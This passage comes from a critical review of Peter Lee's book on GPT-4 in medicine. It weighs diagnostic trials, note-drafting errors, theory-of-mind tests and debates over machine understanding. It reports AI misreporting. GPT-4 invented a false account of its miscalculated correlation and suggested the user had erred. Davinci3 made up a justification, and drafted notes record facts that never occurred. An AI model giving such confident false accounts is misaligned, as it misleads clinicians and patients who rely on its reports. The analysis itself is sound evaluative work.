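GPT-4's two other objections are weak. One is that the clinician didn't specify the blood tests, but she named electrolytes and a blood count. The other is that the signs of malnutrition and heart trouble are unspecified, but GPT-4 then lists several that are in the transcript.

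The errors it misses are worse. The note records a discussion with Meg and her mother about possible hospital treatment. In the transcript, the mother hasn't come into the room yet and nobody mentions hospital. The note also says that Meg "denies feeling suicidal". The clinician asks her, but Meg replies that she is busy and not concerned about happiness, complains about people nagging her, and never answers. The released GPT-4 made the same mistake in its version of the note, which describes her as "not suicidal". Lee writes that this version "looks fine, and indeed it is."

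This error is dangerous because people with anorexia have a high risk of suicide, and the next doctor to read the note would think someone had asked Meg about suicide and received a reassuring answer.

Lee would combine the second session with human review. He writes that people will always have to review GPT-4's output, and he imagines an "AI verifier" joining the doctor, the patient and the AI assistant. A second session takes little effort and can catch some errors, and *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT 4* says that GPT-4 can be very good at this. But both sessions use models with much the same training, so they are likely to find the same falsehoods plausible. A checker that has only the transcript also can't find out what Meg weighs. The clinician knows Meg's weight because she has just put Meg on the scale, but she would have to compare the note with the conversation line by line.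 That takes time, and saving time was the reason for using GPT-4. Kohane noted on the Microsoft Research podcast that when doctors properly reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, it wasn't clear that they saved any time.

### Larger tests of GPT-4

Stanford HAI's *How well do large language models support clinician information needs* compared GPT-4's answers to 64 clinical questions with those of a specialist consultation service. Twelve clinicians reviewed the results and considered 93 percent of GPT-4's answers safe, but only 41 percent of its answers agreed with the service's. Most of the unsafe answers were rated that way because they contained invented citations.

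*Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, 2023) tested GPT-4 on much harder material. The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes puzzling cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis that a test then confirms. The researchers gave GPT-4 the case descriptions without the expert's discussion. Its top choice was correct in 27 of 70 cases (39 percent), and its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 45 (64 percent). This is a very good result for cases chosen because they baffle doctors. However, no doctors took the same test, and some of the cases were published before GPT-4's training data ended, so the data may have included them.

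Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-4 makes doctors better at diagnosis. They ran a randomised trial with 50 physicians, about half of them still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six clinical vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in marked the whole argument, including the findings for and against each diagnosis and the next steps. The cases came from a collection that had never been public, so they are unlikely to have been in GPT-4's training data.

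Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and doctors without it had 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 themselves on the same cases, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, though with so few cases the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

This result complicates the advice to "trust but verify". The doctors in the trial gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, even though it outscored them. Lack of practice may explain some of this, since the doctors received no training, while the researchers wrote their own prompts carefully. But a doctor who checks an AI's answer can also reject a correct one. In Lee's abdominal case, a doctor trusted bad advice, while the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial apparently failed to benefit from good advice. More checking would help with the first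 problem but could make the second worse.

The trial also shows that Kohane was too pessimistic about trials, at least for narrow questions. It needed only fifty doctors and a few written cases to show that access to GPT-4 did not produce a large improvement. It could not determine whether GPT-4 makes patients healthier, the question he thought was too big to test.

### When the AI has to ask

In all of these written cases, as in the exam questions, someone had already decided which facts mattered. Lee's abdominal vignette includes a lactate level because somebody thought to measure it, and without that number the patient would look much less ill. A doctor meeting the patient for the first time would have to ask about her symptoms, examine her and order the right blood tests. Each choice affects what the doctor learns next, and an early wrong guess can misdirect the whole investigation. Kohane's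 newborn case came closer to this because the model had to propose the tests, but he was there to guide it.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers led by Harsha Nori, who also led the exam study of GPT-4, turned 304 of the New England Journal cases into a test of this skill. Each case begins with a brief summary of the patient. The doctor or AI being evaluated can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI requests. It invents plausible results for tests that the original doctors never did, because a blank reply would suggest that the test was irrelevant. Every test has a price, so ordering all of them is a poor strategy.

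The researchers also built a system called MAI-DxO, which makes a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps the list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the work. Using OpenAI's o3, the system solved about 80 percent of the cases, while experienced general physicians solved 20 percent. The comparison was rather unfair because the physicians were not allowed to look anything up.

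Microsoft published a newer study of MAI-DxO in Science in October 2026, in which the system and generalist physicians again worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the system got 83 percent of the very hard journal cases right, while physicians with reference materials got 36 percent. Generalists would normally send such patients to a specialist, so the results on more typical emergency cases are more informative. MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on those cases, and the physicians scored 47 percent.

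This test is far better evidence of diagnostic ability than anything in the book, although it concerns a system built on much newer models than GPT-4. The system chose its own questions and still beat the doctors by a wide margin. But the patients were simulated, and nobody had to feel an abdomen, notice that a patient was avoiding a question, or decide whether to give antibiotics while waiting for a scan.

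### Growth hormone for a boy of 14

Even with a correct diagnosis, doctors still have to decide what to do about it. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), which Kohane co-wrote, describes a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. His growth hormone peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. Doctors in the US generally consider anything above 10 normal, but in many other countries the threshold is 7. He has no known mutation that affects height, and his bones are slightly mature for his age, so he has little time left to grow. Treatment would require about two years of daily injections and might add a couple of centimetres to his height, or nothing.

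The researchers asked GPT-4 to take different roles in the patient's case. Kohane recalled on the Microsoft Research podcast that, as the patient's endocrinologist, it recommended growth hormone and explained why very well. In a separate session, they told it to act for the patient's insurance company, and it recommended against treatment. Kohane called this a "180-degree change" and thought the insurer's version had the better scientific argument.

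GPT-4 wrote a persuasive medical argument for either side of the boy's case, and someone who saw only one of them would have no way of knowing that a line in the prompt had decided the outcome. One could reply that GPT-4 was only filling the role it was given. The case is a close call on which reasonable people disagree, and Yu and colleagues regard the ability to steer a model towards different values as useful. Doctors who work for insurers also turn down treatments that other doctors request, though those doctors have a known employer.

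Kohane has since tested how models choose between patients. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that he decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 simulated pairs, then asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude to make the same choices. The models did well on the straightforward pairs, but agreed with him much less when both patients urgently needed care. He was the only judge, so some of the disagreement may reflect his own values.

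He worries most that instructions like the insurer's could move from the user's prompt into the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, which users normally don't see. The decision about this one boy was worth tens of thousands of dollars a year.

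## Whether GPT-4 understands what it says

GPT-4 wrote arguments for growth hormone when playing the boy's doctor and against it when playing his insurer, so readers may wonder whether it meant either one. Lee devotes chapter 3 to the broader question, which he calls the Big Question, of whether GPT-4 understands what it reads and writes or only matches patterns and strings words together.

Lee reports that most leading AI researchers would say GPT-4 doesn't understand what it says. Timnit Gebru, who studies AI ethics, would call it a "stochastic parrot", a program that produces likely sequences of words with no grasp of their meaning. Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, argues that deep learning, the method behind GPT-4, will always be limited unless engineers add symbolic reasoning and common sense. The linguist Noam Chomsky called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern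 matching". Karmel Allison, Lee's colleague at Microsoft, argues that GPT-4 lacks the physical experience that people bring to reading about things like cold water and fever.

Allison's argument has some force in medicine, where so much of the work concerns pain. But a male obstetrician has never been in labour, and nobody concludes that he doesn't understand it. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because he has felt other kinds of pain, but a lot of medical knowledge comes from books and other people's reports.

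Lee never defines understanding. He also conflates it with producing words "intentionally", though a system might have a working grasp of kidney disease without intending anything. For a doctor deciding whether to rely on GPT-4, it would be more useful to know whether its answers stay correct when the details of a case change.

### Mostly not medicine

Chapter 3 tests GPT-4 on a French idiom, a rap lyric, a sofa, a cheeseburger and a cat. Medicine comes up only in a statistics exercise by Kohane. Chapter 1 says more about GPT-4's understanding of medicine itself. There Lee relies on its explanations, such as the one about the girl's low C3, but says it isn't settled whether GPT-4 can reason about causes. When he asked GPT-4, it replied that it could only simulate causal reasoning, and he rightly points out that this reply proves nothing. He went further in his Countway Library talk, where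 he said that GPT-4 sometimes does things that clearly display causal reasoning.

Chapter 1 also has GPT-4 imagine what the girl is feeling and suggest what her doctor might tell her. It guesses that she is scared and may worry about missing more school. It suggests the doctor say, "It's nothing you did wrong, and it's not contagious." A child might well fear both, though the exam question mentions neither. The kidney disease isn't contagious, but the throat infection that led to it can be. Many doctors would forget to offer this reassurance, but leaflets for parents are full of similar lines, so we can't tell from this answer whether GPT-4 understands the girl or is imitating them well.

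Lee's longest test uses a verse by the rapper Black Thought. GPT-4 writes a fluent commentary on it. Lee could find no source for the ideas online and calls GPT-4's reading of one line "quite astonishing". GPT-4 takes that line, "We converge from urethra and struck gold, eureka", as an image of birth, but sperm leaves the body through the urethra, so the line is about conception. Lee then asks whether the verse uses internal rhyme, meaning rhyme within a line, and says that GPT-4 answers correctly. Its "yes" is right, but its first example is "water" and "fever", which don't rhyme, and its second pairs the last words of two different lines.

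### The trophy and the sofa

Lee credits his common-sense questions to *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023). They distinguish formal competence, knowing the words and rules of a language, from functional competence, using language in the world, which also takes reasoning, general knowledge and social sense. In people, separate brain systems handle the two, and some patients who have lost almost all their language can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Fluent language therefore does not guarantee thought, and Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had strong formal competence but weak functional competence.

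Lee told GPT-4 that a trophy did not fit into a suitcase and asked, "Is it because it was too small?" GPT-4 said no, because a small trophy would fit easily. It added that the trophy was probably too big, or the suitcase too small, or both. The question adapts a well-known Winograd schema, a puzzle in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to. In the original, the trophy doesn't fit because "it" is too small, and the reader has to see that "it" means the suitcase. GPT-4 took "it" to mean the trophy, which is the mistake the puzzle was designed to detect. Lee's wording encourages that reading and the rest of the answer is sensible, so the result is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure.

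He then told GPT-4 to get a sofa onto the roof of a house. It suggested helpers, a ladder, and ropes or a pulley, with many safety warnings. When Lee said he didn't understand the pulley, GPT-4 told him to fix one to a strong point such as the chimney, run a rope from the sofa through it and pull. It said the pulley would "reduce the amount of force needed to lift the sofa". This is wrong, because a single fixed pulley only changes the direction of the pull, and the helpers would still need a force at least equal to the sofa's weight. The misconception is common, and pulling down on a rope is more comfortable than lifting. But Lee says he is amazed by GPT-4's apparent common sense about the physical world, and he doesn't mention the error.

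The sofa problem comes from *Structured, flexible, and robust* (2022), an experiment that gave people and a language model planning problems at three levels of difficulty. The easiest version states the problem plainly, and the other two rule out common answers, so that a model can't succeed by repeating what people usually write. Mahowald and colleagues present the sofa problem at all three levels, but Lee prints only the easiest. Lee and colleagues say that they tried all the paper's examples and dozens of others. GPT-4's answers to the harder versions would have been far more informative than the ones in the book.

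### Robbing banks and stabbing cheeseburgers

The moral questions come from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a system called Delphi. The researchers trained a language model on 1.7 million of ordinary people's judgements of everyday situations, so that it could predict their judgements of new ones. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save a child as OK. It got 92.8 percent of unseen examples right, while GPT-3 got 60.2 percent. Jiang and colleagues concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching.

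GPT-4 told Lee that being poor doesn't justify robbing a bank, that ignoring the boss's call during working hours is generally a bad idea, and that stabbing a cheeseburger is a harmless but unconventional way to eat it. He also asked whether it is ever OK to kill one person to save 1,000. GPT-4 discussed the dilemma without answering, and when he asked for a yes or no, it refused. Lee says GPT-4 seems to show a "mind of its own".

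Lee stresses that GPT-4 answered these questions without Delphi's specialised training. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to avoid harmful answers, and "I cannot condone or encourage illegal activities" sounds very much like a result of that training. If so, GPT-4's good answers support the case for moral teaching at least as much as they undermine it. Lee also gives no score to compare with Delphi's 92.8 percent, only his opinion that every answer was reasonable. Most of the questions he prints are much easier than the growth hormone case.

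### Where John thinks the cat is

Lee's best evidence concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, including false beliefs. Doctors often need it, for example when a patient stops taking a drug because he thinks he is cured. Psychologists have tested young children for it since the 1980s with stories like this one. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. When John returns, he should look in the basket, because he doesn't know Mark moved the cat.

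In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed theory-of-mind tests about as well as a nine-year-old, and suggested that it had theory of mind. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details of the test stories and got very different results. Lee gave GPT-4 the original cat story and two of the altered versions.

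| Story | Correct belief | GPT-3.5's answer (probability) | GPT-4's answer to Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | John: basket | Basket (98%) | Basket |
| See-through containers | John: box | Chest (94%) | Chest, until he sees the cat in the box |
| Question about Mark | Mark: box | Basket (99%) | Box |

In the see-through version, a glass chest replaces the basket and the box is transparent plastic. John has walked into the room, so he can see where the cat is. GPT-4's answer begins with the statement that he "would likely think that the cat is still in the glass chest". Ullman had models complete the sentence "John thinks that the cat is in the", and by that standard GPT-4's opening is the same wrong answer that GPT-3.5 gave. The next part of the answer is that John would be surprised to see the cat in the transparent box. GPT-4 therefore did account for John being able to see the cat,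 but only after giving the answer that fits the original story. A generous marker could read the opening sentence as describing John's belief just before he came in. Lee does not comment on this and later counts the answer as correct.

Other models tend to miss that delayed inference. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) made step-by-step changes to Ullman's story about a see-through container of food and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. The weakness may therefore have more to do with everyday facts about seeing than with beliefs.

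GPT-4 answered the question about Mark correctly. It said that John would think the cat was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box, because Mark had put it there himself. It added that the cat would find both men rude. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised this version, because Ullman's paper appeared in February 2023, well after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff.

Later results are also mixed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 matched people on a large set of standard false-belief tasks and beat them at understanding irony. But the tasks were probably in its training data, and models that pass the standard versions sometimes fail reworded ones. Many of the errors on Ullman's stories disappear when the prompt states what the physical details imply.

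### A wrong number and an invented excuse

In the one medical exercise in chapter 3, Kohane gave GPT-4 a patient's salt intake and blood pressure on ten consecutive days. Both rose, and he asked whether the salt had caused the rise in pressure. GPT-4 answered that ten days of data couldn't establish the cause and that this would take a controlled study. Lee approves of the answer, and it is statistically correct, but it contains almost no medicine. It doesn't mention the many trials showing that salt tends to raise blood pressure. It also doesn't point out that by the tenth day the patient is eating about 58 grams of salt, more than ten times the World Health Organization's recommended limit. Kohane presumably made the numbers up, but a doctor who saw them in a chart would first ask whether they were a mistake.

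Kohane then asked for the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of figures follow a straight line. GPT-4 gave 0.88. When he replied that he had got 0.97, it suggested that he might have entered the data wrongly, used a different formula or rounded differently. It acknowledged the error only after he pasted in his computer's output, which confirmed 0.97. It wrote that it had forgotten to square one of the terms in the sum of squared deviations.

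GPT-4's explanation, that it left one distance from the average unsquared when calculating the correlation, can't be true. The formula divides a measure of how the two series move together by a measure of how much each one varies, and the divisor is calculated from the squares of those distances. Nearly all the distances in Kohane's data are greater than 1, and the single exception is too small to matter. Leaving one unsquared would make the divisor smaller and the correlation larger, so the error would have produced 0.97 or more, not 0.88.

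Lee suspects that GPT-4 made the reason up, and he advises users to be especially alert when it tells them that they are wrong. But he doesn't extend this suspicion to its other explanations. Davinci3 had done something similar with the rap lyric. When Lee complained that the last line lacked the internal rhyme he had asked for in every line, it replied that the line was too powerful to "mess with", although it had just added "is a keen thrust" to the end. If GPT-4 can give a convincing but false account of how it reached a wrong answer, its accounts of how it reached right answers are weak evidence too. Chapter 1's case for its medical understanding rests on such accounts.

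### Not disproved

Lee argues that a system like GPT-4 can be tested only through language. He says GPT-4 passed all the research tests he tried, so those tests do not show that it lacks understanding.

Researchers can look inside a model as well as study its language, and Mahowald and colleagues cite evidence that some models internally track the things a text describes. But OpenAI had not given outsiders that access to GPT-4, so for most people in 2023 Lee was right in practice that language was the only means of judging whether it understood.

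His claim that GPT-4 passed everything is weaker. He mostly prints one answer per question, with no marking scheme and no second judge, and he overlooked the pulley and the opening of the see-through answer. Ullman also argues that one failure can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred simple products like 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. A later version of Mahowald and colleagues' paper reports a similar pattern in GPT-4, which does well at arithmetic with small numbers but not with large ones.

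Lee sees a contradiction in scientists who say that language is less than thought and then use language to test for thought. But a test can be better at exposing ignorance than at proving knowledge. A written driving test can identify people who probably shouldn't be on the road without showing that everyone who passes can park. Ullman adds that people also judge words by what produced them. Nobody thinks a device wishes them well when its sensor triggers a recording that says "have a nice day". He would therefore doubt that a language model had theory of mind even if it passed every variation of a test for it.

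Lee can fairly conclude that the tests don't prove GPT-4 lacks understanding, but this is a weak claim because it doesn't show that GPT-4 does understand. Medical boards require positive evidence of competence before they license a doctor.

He replies that humans might not meet a higher standard. If GPT-4 is a stochastic parrot, he writes, perhaps the bigger task is to prove that people are more than that. He told the Countway Library audience that he could make anyone in the room stumble as GPT-4 does. This is a fair answer to people who post one silly mistake online and treat it as settling the question, but it also means that one clever answer about a cat doesn't prove much. People also have other reasons to credit each other with understanding, since they have similar brains and learn from far less text than a language model does.

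### Does it matter?

Lee told the same audience that common-sense planning, causal reasoning and sound moral decisions "provably should not be possible" in a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-4. GPT-4's abilities surprised many experts, but that does not mean they had been proved impossible. The research Lee cites in chapter 3 makes weaker claims. Mahowald and colleagues say they are not predicting hard limits for systems built on language models, and Ullman thinks machines could in principle have any human mental ability. Delphi, which is itself a transformer, was predicting people's moral judgements in 2021.

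Goldberg had less patience with the question. Lee said she allowed him one chapter on it, and she told the audience that from the patient's point of view "we don't care", because "it does what it does". Patients take many drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, but regulators approve those drugs after trials in people like the ones who will take them, and nobody had tested GPT-4 that way. Goldberg also said that despite their expertise, Lee and Kohane were mostly "throwing stuff at GPT-4 and seeing what it does".

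Kohane worried about GPT-4's training data. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which medical sources it included, and he pointed out that medicine in Southeast Asia may differ a little from medicine in Boston. A patient couldn't tell which of the two an answer reflected.

Whether a model matches patterns or understands matters most when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern, which a good doctor notices and points out. Griot and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning*, tested models for this ability with medical questions, some of which had no correct option. The models consistently failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers anyway. GPT-4 was well calibrated on the licensing exam questions, but those always included a right answer, so its calibration there doesn't show that it would notice when every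 option is wrong.
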